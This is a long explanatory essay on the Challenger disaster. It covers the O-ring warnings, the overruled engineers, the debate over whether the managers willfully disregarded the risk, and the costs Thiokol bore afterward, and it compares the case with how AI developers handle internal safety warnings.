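# The Challenger Disaster and Whether Fear of Embarrassment Stops AI Developers from Suppressing Safety Concerns

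## What happened before the Challenger launch, and why compare it with AI development?

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. One of them, Christa McAuliffe, was a high school teacher whom the US space agency, NASA, had put aboard to revive public interest in shuttle flights. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, which were built by the contractor Morton Thiokol. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had advised against it because cold could impair the rubber seals in those joints. Their managers first backed the advice, then withdrew it after NASA officials objected.

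Within weeks the public learned that the warning had been overruled, which disgraced both organizations. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also employ people who worry about harm that has not yet happened, and fear of similar disgrace may or may not make those companies listen. An internal safety warning is a concern that staff or contractors raise inside an organization before any harm occurs. Exposure is the moment when outsiders learn that someone overruled or hid the warning. A reputational sanction is a loss, beyond fines and damages, that a person or firm suffers because others think worse of them. Deterrence occurs when the prospect of a penalty prevents the act it would punish.

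### The joint and its O-rings

Each booster motor consisted of steel segments that workers stacked at the launch site. The lower rim of one segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped groove (the clevis) on the segment below, and 177 steel pins held this "field joint" together. The joint was about 12 feet across and was ringed by two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick. Heat-resistant putty lay between them and the burning fuel. At ignition, gas pressure would push the primary O-ring into the narrow gap between tang and clevis, sealing it. If that ring failed, the secondary ring behind it would seal the gap.

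The Rogers Commission's official *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the trouble to 1977, when Thiokol filled a motor case with water under high pressure and found that the joint bent open instead of closing as designed. The secondary ring could then lose contact with the metal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which supervised the boosters, objected in writing. One memo from January 1979 called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to the memo, and the design did not change.

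In 1980 NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", which meant that its total failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, but that it had a backup (the R stood for "redundant"). Marshall dropped the R in December 1982, after its managers concluded from tests that the secondary ring stopped working once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure. Under the new rating, "Criticality 1", a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Program rules required a backup, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

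Cold mattered because the seal had to form in a fraction of a second, and cold rubber is stiff and springs back slowly. Thiokol estimated in August 1985 that the secondary O-ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal after that, and had only a slight chance after 330 milliseconds. Thiokol had also tested O-rings by squeezing them between plates, then moving the plates apart at roughly the speed at which the joint opened. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered when the testers stopped after ten minutes. The tests showed that cold slowed the ring's recovery, but did not establish a temperature at which the joint became unsafe.

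### What earlier flights had shown

NASA recovered the boosters from the sea after each flight, so engineers could inspect the rings. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch them, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inch out of a primary ring. Damage became common in 1984, after NASA and Thiokol began using higher air pressure to check the field joints for leaks. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through them at ignition. The two organizations kept flying the shuttle and worked out how much damage a ring could bear. They predicted at most 0.090 inch of erosion, and in the laboratory a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed.

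The coldest launch before Challenger's was in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Gas blew past the primary rings in two field joints and left soot that the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly described as black "just like coal". For the first time, heat also reached a secondary ring. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made such "blow-by" more likely, but judged the risk acceptable. An 18-page analysis was then cut to a single chart on its way to NASA headquarters, and the chart did not mention temperature.

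Worse damage was found that June in a nozzle joint, where the nozzle met the motor case. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch, almost twice the predicted maximum. The secondary ring had also begun to erode. In July Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, which differed in design from the field joint that later failed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that a failed prediction for one joint should have cast doubt on the prediction for the other. He answered that the nozzle ring had probably never been able to seal, and that a stronger leak check would now catch that defect.

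The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Five days before the accident, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy called a mistake. The entry followed a written request from Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's solid rocket motor project and would soon become the best-known dissenter. His colleague Brian Russell, who had prepared the request, told the commission he did so because he was asked to.

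Other messages inside Thiokol were blunter. On July 31, 1985, Boisjoly warned the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, of "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force, and in October Robert Ebeling, a manager who supported it, began a report to McDonald with the word "HELP!" because other departments were delaying the work. Yet at an August briefing in Washington, Thiokol and Marshall managers had told NASA headquarters that the repair needed to go faster but that flying remained safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving each round makes the next seem safer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named the pattern the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known fault as normal because nothing has gone wrong yet.

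### The evening of January 27

NASA called off a launch attempt on January 27 because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 22°F overnight. At about 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, Ebeling met with Boisjoly and other engineers in Utah, and they agreed that this temperature was far outside the range of their data. Ebeling called McDonald, who was in Florida for the launch. McDonald arranged a conference call with Marshall and asked that Lund take part, so that engineers rather than program managers would make the decision.

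During a preliminary call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay. He urged his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program from Houston. But Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed study. He told the Rogers Commission that the decision not to take the matter higher was his own.

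The main call, which nobody recorded, began at 8:45 p.m. and linked about 30 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers went through their charts, some handwritten. When NASA asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he could not. Lund then gave the company's conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Thiokol expected the O-rings to be at 29°F or less at launch.

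NASA officials objected to the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said it appalled him, although he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the secondary ring would hold if the primary was slow to seal, and that Thiokol was in effect writing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. According to Ebeling, Mulloy exclaimed, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy later said people had taken such words out of context, and that he had only been testing the logic of a 53°F limit.

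A more substantial objection concerned a flight in October 1985, when soot had passed an O-ring at 75°F. If that could happen on a warm day, cold might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the soot at 53°F had been much heavier and blacker, but he had no further evidence to offer. Both sides were looking only at flights with damage. The commission later included the flights without damage and found that O-rings had been damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four at 63°F or colder. The engineers' own records therefore supported a stronger case than the one they presented, and the managers who called the evidence inconclusive had not made this comparison either.

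Joseph Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programs, told NASA that he could not recommend launching. He then asked for five minutes to talk privately, which became half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. The managers were reassured by a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inch cut out of it. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint for them again and gave up when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, which also failed to persuade them. In an account on the Online Ethics Center's website, Boisjoly recalled Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Only the four executives voted, and all of them chose to launch.

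Lund later testified that the burden of proof had switched without his noticing. Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready, but that night it was trying to show that the motor would fail. In Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026), Russell called that impossible, since the engineers claimed only that the risk had risen sharply. Thiokol's $800 million contract was also up for renewal that year and carried a $10 million penalty for any delay the boosters caused. The commission concluded that the company had reversed itself to please a major customer. But Mason denied that NASA's remarks had swayed him much, and people still dispute whether the managers knowingly disregarded the danger.

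When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. None of the engineers spoke, and Russell has regretted his silence ever since. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz in person. He told them that if something went wrong, he would not want to stand before a board of inquiry and explain why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified temperatures. The two officials were therefore told explicitly, hours before the launch, that an inquiry could expose the decision, and they did not change their minds. McDonald refused to sign the launch authorization (KPBS, 2021), and Kilminster signed it instead. Mulloy testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature.

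About half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area. They did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the parties had resolved it. Mulloy explained that the issue belonged at his level and broke no formal launch rule. Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had known nothing of Thiokol's objections, as did the head of Kennedy Space Center and NASA's chief of spaceflight. Thomas added that he would not have launched had he known.

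### How the warning came out

After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, NASA persuaded the president to let it investigate itself. It did not try to keep control of the Challenger investigation, according to Logsdon's *Return to Flight*. On February 3, President Ronald Reagan named a 13-member commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. NASA's witnesses told the commission little at first. At the first public hearing, on February 6, Lovingood mentioned the conference call but said only that there had been some concern about the cold and that Thiokol had recommended going ahead.

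Three days later the New York Times published internal NASA documents about the O-rings. Rogers called a closed session for February 10 and told NASA's officials that he hoped they would volunteer information in future. That afternoon Mulloy described the call, including Thiokol's point that no O-ring had flown below 53°F. He left out the recommendation against launching and said that everyone had concluded there was "no problem with the predicted temperatures". According to the Rogers Commission's transcript, Mulloy told Rogers that McDonald, who was sitting at the back, wanted to make a point. Most retellings describe this as an interruption, and McDonald later remembered being unable to restrain himself. McDonald told the commission that Thiokol had advised against launching below 53°F, and Rogers asked him to stand up and say it again, louder. Under questioning, McDonald also said that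 the company had changed its position afterward.

At a televised hearing the next day, Feynman put a piece of O-ring rubber into a glass of ice water and showed that it did not spring back after he squeezed it. Nautilus' *How Richard Feynman Found the Root of the Challenger Disaster* quotes him as saying, "I believe that has some significance for our problem." Thiokol had measured the same effect the year before, but Feynman let television viewers see it.

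The commission heard Thiokol's engineers and managers under oath on February 14, in another closed session. Logsdon describes that session as the turning point. The members decided that nobody who had taken part in the launch decision should help NASA support the inquiry, and they widened its scope from a failed seal to the agency's management. Most of the story was still secret on February 20, when the radio network NPR broadcast a detailed account of the conference call from two anonymous Thiokol engineers, whom it identified decades later as Boisjoly and Ebeling. Their employer had ordered them not to talk, and they feared for their jobs. Public hearings followed within days. When the commission published its report in June 1986, it concluded that the faulty joint caused the accident and that the flawed decision to launch contributed to it. The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, a national television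 news program, spent its entire broadcast that evening on the findings.

### The comparison with AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its published safety framework sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and the faults it knows of. Warnings inside such a company tend to come from researchers who test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behavior, from security staff, and from contracted outside testers. Their position resembles that of Thiokol's engineers in some ways. Release dates put pressure on them, as the launch schedule did on the engineers in 1986. The company holds most of the evidence, including the results of tests that never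 reach a system card. They also depend on the company for their pay, and often for shares and for access to the models they study, so they can lose a lot by speaking out.

The differences are at least as important. Thiokol's engineers could point to 53°F as the edge of their experience, and the motor had a qualified temperature range, although the two sides argued that night about what it covered. Nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI models, and each developer largely sets its own, so it is harder to say afterward that a manager exceeded one. A shuttle accident also leaves wreckage, and film of the flame helped investigators identify the failed joint within days, whereas a fault in a model may contribute to a fraud or a bad medical decision that no one ever traces back to it. NASA, Thiokol's customer, could have accepted a delay without losing the flight to anyone else. An AI developer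 that holds back a model may see a rival release a similar one the same month, so a manager who wants to overrule a warning can argue that waiting would protect nobody.

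## Did the managers knowingly disregard the warnings?

The threat of a penalty can deter only people who realize they are taking a risk they could be blamed for. Heavier speeding fines do not slow down a driver who misreads the speedometer. The lesson of the Challenger case about disgrace as a deterrent therefore depends on what the managers at Thiokol and Marshall believed on the night of January 27. Willful disregard means going ahead despite knowing of a serious warning and having no good reason to reject it. Someone who weighs the warning and wrongly concludes that it is weak has instead misjudged the evidence. The managers knew of the warning, since they had discussed it for about two hours, but people still disagree about whether they thought they had a good reason to reject it.

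Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* points out that the legal control of organizations relies heavily on deterrence. This approach is based on the assumption that people weigh the consequences before they misbehave, and it mostly leaves out how their preferences form. Vaughan offers the Challenger launch as evidence against that assumption.

### Four accounts of the decision

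The Rogers Commission put much of the blame on poor communication. It thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials with the final say would have launched if they had known all the facts, and it criticized Marshall's managers for trying to settle serious problems among themselves. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring trouble and that the record of the pre-launch reviews would show it, but the commission found no mention of it in several inches of paperwork for the flight. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, asked Mulloy why he had not taken the matter higher. Kutyna said that if he himself had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

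Yet the commission did not accuse these managers of knowing that the launch was dangerous, and wrote that neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers seemed to regard the O-ring damage as critical in the reviews before the flight. Aldrich, whom they had not told, could only conclude that they had not thought the concern significant enough to pass on. Cecil Houston, Marshall's representative at the launch site, suspected that rivalry between NASA centers was the reason. According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Marshall center, he told investigators that Mulloy and Reinartz had not wanted to mention the matter to an official from another center, although "we had always done it before".

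Boisjoly and McDonald described something closer to a deliberate override. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favor of launching, and that nobody asked him to help write the final chart. Besides the renewal of its contract, Thiokol had other reasons to please NASA that month. On December 26, 1985, NASA had announced bidding rules for a second supplier of booster motors, which threatened Thiokol's monopoly. Thiokol's existing contract also paid fees of up to 14 percent of its value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for the company's safety record. A failed mission, however, would bring a large penalty.

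Lund, who changed his vote, had known for six months how bad a failure could be. The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* reprints the memo that Boisjoly sent him in July 1985. Boisjoly wrote that if the damage recently found in a nozzle joint occurred in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Lund wrote in August that a leak at any joint would be catastrophic. Nobody at Thiokol disputed how severe a failure would be, so the managers had to judge how likely one was and whether cold made it more likely.

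Boisjoly's testimony in 1986 was milder than what he said later. He told the commission that managers had the right to hear engineers out and then decide for themselves, and that these managers had made "a very tough decision" under pressure. In a 2003 interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Forgotten Lessons of Challenger Seen as Haunting NASA*, he described Kilminster and Mulloy as "just stroking themselves to relieve the guilt". McDonald had been less clear on the call than he meant to be. Just before Thiokol's private discussion, he remarked that the leak check left the secondary ring in position to seal. He later said that he had meant to warn about the primary ring, which the same check pushed the wrong way. Hardy and most of the others took the remark as an argument for launching. The wish to please NASA explains why Thiokol's managers wanted a reason to say yes, but it does not show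 that they disbelieved the reason they found.

Marshall's managers said that they had studied the joint for years and had misjudged it. *The Challenger Accident* largely supports them and criticizes the commission for dismissing their testimony. The managers reasoned that pressure in the motor rose so fast at ignition that it would force even a stiff primary ring into place. If that ring was too slow, gas would reach the secondary ring and seal it before the joint opened. Some tests supported this reasoning. Four motors fired on the ground at 47°F to 52°F had not leaked, although workers had packed the putty in those motors by a method they could not use on Challenger's. In two other tests an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, but in a test device rather than a real joint. A Thiokol computer model rated a burn-through as improbable, but it could hardly have done otherwise because its data came from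 flights and tests that had all ended without disaster. Mulloy concluded that the launch carried "essentially the same risk" as every flight since the erosion first appeared.

These managers' statements before the accident are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements afterward. Hardy had told his advisers, "for God's sake, don't let me make a dumb mistake", which suggests he did not think he was making one. But he did not poll all his engineers. Ben Powers, who worked on the motor at Marshall, told his boss that he supported Thiokol "100 percent" and that it was too cold to launch, but his boss did not pass this on to Hardy. *The Recovery*, the next chapter of the same history, records that Lovingood called the handling of the joint "a terrible error in judgment" after the accident. Mulloy told the Los Angeles Times that they had not ignored the problem but had "underestimated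 the risk".

An episode from August 1985 is hard to explain as an innocent mistake. While Marshall and Thiokol were preparing to brief NASA headquarters on the O-rings, Marshall evidently told Thiokol to delete the conclusion that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Marshall's managers doubted this conclusion, so they may have thought they were removing an error. Even so, they kept a disputed warning from the people best placed to ask about it, five months before the launch, when they were not under the time pressure of a countdown.

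Vaughan expected to find misconduct. About halfway through a year spent reading the commission's hearings, she realized that she "had made a tremendous mistake", according to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. She had picked the three most controversial rule violations for close study, and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules in each case. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance that quotes her at length, gives the waivers as an example. Commission members treated them as reckless, but a waiver was a formal NASA procedure.

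In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan described how normalization of deviance worked. Engineers found damage, analyzed it, and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. The shuttle's safe return then seemed to confirm their analysis. When somewhat worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design, which had allowed for none. Vaughan called this "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Schedule and budget pressures made compromises on safety seem ordinary. Reports also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy, so senior officials saw each incident as minor. She rejected Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette because engineers and managers alike believed that flying was safe. If she is right, the threat of disgrace would have had little effect, since none of them thought they were doing anything disgraceful.

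Her argument explains the waivers better than the silence toward senior officials. NASA required managers to report launch constraints to Aldrich's office, as the Rogers Commission noted, but Marshall had not reported this one. NASA had relaxed other reporting rules in 1983, which may have caused some honest confusion, but managers still had to report Criticality 1 problems to higher levels. The evening of January 27 was also unusual because Thiokol had never before recommended against a launch, according to Aerossurance. Going from 53°F to 29°F in a single flight is hard to describe as the gradual drift by which a group might come to accept slightly worse damage each time.

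### What the temperature data showed

The argument on the call centered on the leaks on the flights at 53°F and 75°F. The leaks on the colder flight were plainly worse, since gas had blackened the grease along a 110-degree arc of one joint and an 80-degree arc of a joint on the other booster. Hardy reasoned that since gas had leaked at all temperatures, temperature did not cause the leaks. This was a weak inference, like concluding that smoking is harmless because non-smokers also get lung cancer.

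The comparison also left out the flights without damage, which the commission later added. The seven flights with damage in the field joints took place between 53°F and 75°F, with no obvious pattern. But a list of damaged flights cannot show how often cold flights suffer damage, because it omits any undamaged cold flights. Of the 24 flights with data, the 17 undamaged ones had all taken place at 66°F or warmer, and the four coldest had all suffered damage.

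If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights were a random selection from the 24, the probability that they would include all four of the coldest flights would be 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about one in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence that temperature mattered, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the results. Still, anyone with the flight records could have done this arithmetic in a few minutes, and it would have answered Hardy's objection.

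A complete chart might not have stopped the launch. All four cold flights had returned safely despite the damage, and none had been nearly as cold as 29°F. The chart would have shown that damage was almost certain, but not that the joint would fail. Thiokol's final argument for launching was that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far. A manager who believed that could have accepted the chart and launched anyway. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that a full display of the data would probably have changed the decision. Aerossurance adds that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had yet collected in one place.

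Nobody seems to have hidden the undamaged flights. Thiokol's engineers had the stronger motive to include them, and they left them out too. They had only an afternoon to prepare and reused charts they had presented in support of earlier launches. Both sides also mixed data from the nozzle joints and the field joints. Damage to the nozzle joints had little to do with temperature. It rose with the pressure used in the leak check, from 12 percent of flights at the lowest pressure to 88 percent at the highest. Including it made the effect of cold on the field joints harder to see.

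NASA's distrust of statistics did not help. During the Apollo program, General Electric estimated the chance of a successful moon landing at less than 5 percent, and NASA then stopped making such calculations. *The Recovery* reports that Will Willoughby, who ran the agency's quality office at the time, said statistics "have no place in engineering analysis anywhere".

Boisjoly could not give NASA numbers, and Feynman later pointed out to him that he could never have proved the seals would fail in the cold, since five of the field joints on Challenger itself had held. The managers made a serious error about the burden of proof by asking for more certainty than even the accident provided, but people can make that error while sincerely believing they are being rigorous.

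### Why earlier damage made the launch seem safer

NASA headquarters learned in an August 1985 briefing that hot gas had eroded only 5 of 111 primary rings in the field joints. Erosion therefore looked rare, and it also looked harmless because every shuttle had returned safely. People can see a close call as a warning or a success, and Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, proposed that managers tend to see it as a success. They defined a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. They also distinguished the risk that people feel from the risk they would calculate. Someone might accept the stated odds of failure and still feel safer after hearing that earlier dangers had ended well.

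To test this, Dillon and Tinsley ran computer-based experiments. In one, participants read the same data on failures, but only one group also received a final paragraph about near misses, so any systematic difference between the groups' choices should come from that paragraph. In later work with Matthew Cronin, they showed that people who see near misses as disasters that did not happen underestimate the danger and make riskier decisions. The security writer Schneier (2015) reproduces their summary in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. The title of the work with Cronin refers to near misses that "amplify or attenuate" risky decisions, so near misses can also make people more cautious, depending on how they interpret what happened.

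These experiments support Vaughan on an important point, because they show that ordinary people can take more risk after a lucky escape even when they have no customer to please and nothing to conceal. But the managers had help interpreting the earlier flights. Boisjoly had explained in writing why the damage of 1985 was a warning, and he and Thompson explained it again on January 27. Mulloy himself said in 1988 that if there was one fatal error, it was accepting the 1985 flight on which a primary ring was destroyed and the secondary ring damaged.

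The evidence suggests that the managers misjudged the danger of the launch rather than willfully disregarding it. They had technical reasons for their confidence, though some were bad, and colleagues who knew the hardware had shared that confidence for years. Their conduct toward their superiors is harder to excuse. Even if Mulloy and Reinartz thought the engineers were wrong, they could have seen that Aldrich would want to hear about a two-hour dispute over whether to launch.

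### McDonald's remark about a board of inquiry

If disgrace deters people, reminding them of it when they are making a decision should have some effect. McDonald gave Mulloy and Reinartz such a reminder. In his 1986 testimony, printed by the Rogers Commission, he recalled telling them that "if we're wrong and something goes wrong on this flight," he would not want to be the person who had to stand up and say that he had approved flying outside the limits for which the motor was qualified.

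The version McDonald gave the Los Angeles Times 17 years later is almost the same as the 1986 passage, except that it leaves out "if we're wrong" and adds "I just got a blank look." In the commission's chronology, the others instead told McDonald that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice. Both could be true, but the only source for the blank look is the memory of McDonald, whose career had suffered because he spoke out. In the testimony that the commission printed, Mulloy recalled McDonald bringing up ice on the launch pad and rough seas that night, but did not mention a board of inquiry.

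The commission also left the timing unclear. McDonald's testimony places the remark during Thiokol's private discussion, when the company's latest advice was still not to launch. The chronology places it after 11:15 p.m., by which time Thiokol had reversed itself. McDonald may have said it twice. If he said it only after the reversal, Mulloy had already asked Kilminster to send the new recommendation in writing. Mulloy could then expect to show any future board a document in which the contractor advised him to launch, which would have made the threat less frightening.

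Even without that document, the threat may have seemed remote. The penalty a person expects is roughly the chance of an accident, times the chance that an inquiry would uncover the warning, times the harm to that person's career and name. About 30 people had taken part in the call, so after a fatal accident the warning was very likely to come out, and the harm would be great. But Mulloy thought the chance of an accident was no higher than on earlier flights, which had all returned safely, and even a severe penalty is a weak deterrent when the risk seems negligible. A delay, by contrast, would have had immediate drawbacks.

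At least one person on Marshall's side could imagine the consequences. William Riehl, a materials engineer listening in Alabama, wrote in his notes that Mulloy was now the "NASA-wide deadman" for the boosters. His meaning is uncertain, but the note reads like a prediction that Mulloy would take the blame.

The prospect of an inquiry did seem to matter to McDonald, who refused to sign the launch recommendation and later called that the smartest thing he ever did. But he already believed the launch was dangerous and had opposed it before he mentioned a board of inquiry. Fear of having to answer for the launch can at most explain why he refused to sign.

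## Who paid for the Challenger decision, and how much?

The inquiry that McDonald had warned of began within days of the accident, and it exposed the dispute that Mulloy and Reinartz had kept from their superiors. How much that exposure should frighten other managers depends partly on what happened to the people and the company involved as a result. Thiokol's shares lost value, and the company lost money on its NASA contract. Several managers left their jobs, and eventually so did one of the engineers who had tried to stop the launch.

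### Thiokol's share price

News of the explosion reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47 a.m., eight minutes after it happened. By 11:52 so many investors were trying to sell Morton Thiokol's shares that the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in them for 52 minutes. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, compared Thiokol with the three other main shuttle contractors. Thiokol closed the day down 11.86 percent, while Lockheed fell 2.14 percent, Rockwell 2.48 percent and Martin Marietta 3.25 percent. Thiokol's fall was more than six times its usual daily swing and cut its market value by about $200 million. An event study like this one estimates how much news cost a firm from the unusual movement of its share price.

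An earlier paper, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues, 1996), also found that investors singled out Thiokol, but within days rather than within the hour. The damage spread only to contractors that got more than 5 percent of their revenue from NASA. Blose and his colleagues described Thiokol as the firm most likely to be affected, which does not necessarily mean the firm at fault.

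In *Crowds and market caps*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2005) pointed out that the shuttle would stop flying for a long time whatever had caused the accident, and that this would hurt a rocket specialist more than three large, diversified companies. The journalist James Surowiecki, who had used the case as an example in his book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, replied in the comments that Thiokol was itself a small conglomerate that made salt, chemicals and air bags.

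Maloney and Mulherin quantified the objection. NASA accounted for 18.23 percent of Thiokol's sales, compared with 8.53 percent for Lockheed, 10.95 percent for Martin Marietta and 11.86 percent for Rockwell. They calculated that Thiokol's shares should have dropped about 4.5 percent if investors had worried only about a pause in shuttle flights. By that reasoning, the remaining seven percentage points or so of the drop, worth roughly $125 million, reflected a suspicion that Thiokol's rockets were to blame. The calculation assumes that a company's shares fall in proportion to NASA's share of its sales. Profits might be a better guide, but they give nearly the same answer, because the shuttle brought in about 20 percent of Thiokol's profits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Faces Stiff Competition*.

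The market's reaction to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 makes the 1986 drop weaker evidence that investors had worked out who was at fault. By then Thiokol belonged to Alliant Techsystems, whose shares sank nearly 12 percent on the first trading day after the accident. The Utah broadcaster KSL attributed the drop to concern about a halt in flights. But the boosters had worked, and investigators traced the accident to foam from the external fuel tank, made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had lost only about 3 percent. Surowiecki thought traders had remembered Challenger and blamed the boosters out of habit. Quiggin's explanation, that the booster business simply depended more on the shuttle, fits both drops at least as well.

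On January 28 the public did not know that any engineer had objected, so the stock market's reaction that day is no evidence of what investors thought about the overruled engineers. Most investors could know only that a shuttle had exploded and that Thiokol had built two of the parts most likely to explode. Maloney and Mulherin found no reported share sales by Thiokol insiders that day, but the law did not require engineers and junior managers to report their trades, so someone who knew about the conference call may have sold.

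If investors penalized Thiokol for disregarding the warning, its shares should have fallen again in February, when the warning became public. The New York Times reported on February 7 that NASA had worried about the effects of cold, and on February 19 it carried an engineer's account of arguing against the launch. NPR's broadcast and the public hearings followed within a week. Investors who considered an overruled warning worse than a faulty seal had good reason to sell again. Maloney and Mulherin charted the shares over the following two months and found that Thiokol's stayed down while those of the other three contractors kept pace with the market or beat it, but they mention no second drop.

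They did not measure the effect of the February disclosures separately, and those weeks brought other bad news. NASA suspended production of the motors on February 4, and two weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that Thiokol was cutting jobs at the booster plant. A modest penalty for overruling the engineers' warning would therefore be hard to detect. Analysts seemed to give the disclosures little weight. Several brokerages said that the market had overreacted to the accident, among them Piper Jaffray on March 6, after the public hearings. In April, when anyone who followed the news knew about the engineers, the Value Line investment survey called the accident "only a moderate setback" for the company.

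Maloney and Mulherin also compared the $200 million with what the accident cost Thiokol in later years:

| Cost to Thiokol | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Settlements with the astronauts' families | $7 million | Amount paid |
| Fee given up to NASA | $10 million | Amount forfeited |
| Repair work without profit | $40 million | Assumed 10 percent profit on $409 million of work |
| Withdrawal from bidding for the next booster | $150 million | Assumed 10 percent profit on a $1.5 billion contract |

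The total of $207 million is close to the first day's loss, which they took as a sign that investors had forecast the damage well. But $150 million of it comes from the contract that Thiokol stopped competing for in June 1988, and counting the full amount assumes that Thiokol would have won that contract but for the accident. If it had only an even chance, the expected loss from the contract falls to $75 million and the total to $132 million. Thiokol was going to face competition even without the accident, because NASA had announced its search for a second supplier a month before the launch, and a rival, Hercules, was already building a $140 million plant 90 miles from Thiokol's.

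The withdrawal is also the only item in the table that could count as a reputational sanction. The other three were either compensation or terms Thiokol accepted to settle with NASA. We cannot tell even from the lost contract whether the company's reputation suffered because its joint was badly designed or because its managers had overruled people who said it was.

### The contract with NASA

NASA could not easily replace Thiokol, the only company equipped to make the boosters. Thiokol's spokesman, Thomas Russell, said a competitor would need at least five years to start taking work away. As long as the shuttle flew, he said, "we're going to have the contract." The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* reported his remarks about a month after the accident, when talks on an order for 120 more rockets were about to resume.

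NASA and Thiokol still had to settle who would pay for the failed joint. *Space Shuttle* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, examines their agreement. NASA considered several remedies. It could declare a "category I mission failure", which meant the loss of lives or of the shuttle, and cut Thiokol's fee by $10 million. It could have Thiokol redesign the joints without earning a fee, or demand that Thiokol replace the destroyed hardware at its own expense, possibly including the shuttle itself. That last remedy might have ruined the company. Boisjoly put the value of the lost hardware at more than $2 billion, while investors had valued all of Morton Thiokol at about $1.7 billion before the accident, judging by the share-price figures.

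To enforce its rights in court, NASA would have had to prove that the joint did not meet the contract's specifications. Marshall's chief counsel thought it could, but he expected Thiokol to contest the claim. Thiokol could argue that the temperature requirements were ambiguous, or that NASA had waived them by accepting the design. It might also claim that NASA had used "economic duress" to extract the launch recommendation, since the two were then negotiating the next contract. A trial would therefore have examined NASA's conduct on the night of January 27 as well as Thiokol's. According to GAO, NASA settled because the outcome was uncertain and a long lawsuit might harm the space program.

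Under the February 1987 agreement, Thiokol "voluntarily" gave up $10 million on the condition that NASA not formally conclude that the company was responsible or liable for the accident. NASA officials told GAO that they considered Thiokol culpable and had said so throughout the negotiations. The Rogers Commission had already publicly blamed the joint, so a formal finding by NASA could have added little to the company's disgrace, but it might have helped people who were suing. Thiokol's condition looks more like protection against damages than an attempt to save its reputation, although it could have served both purposes.

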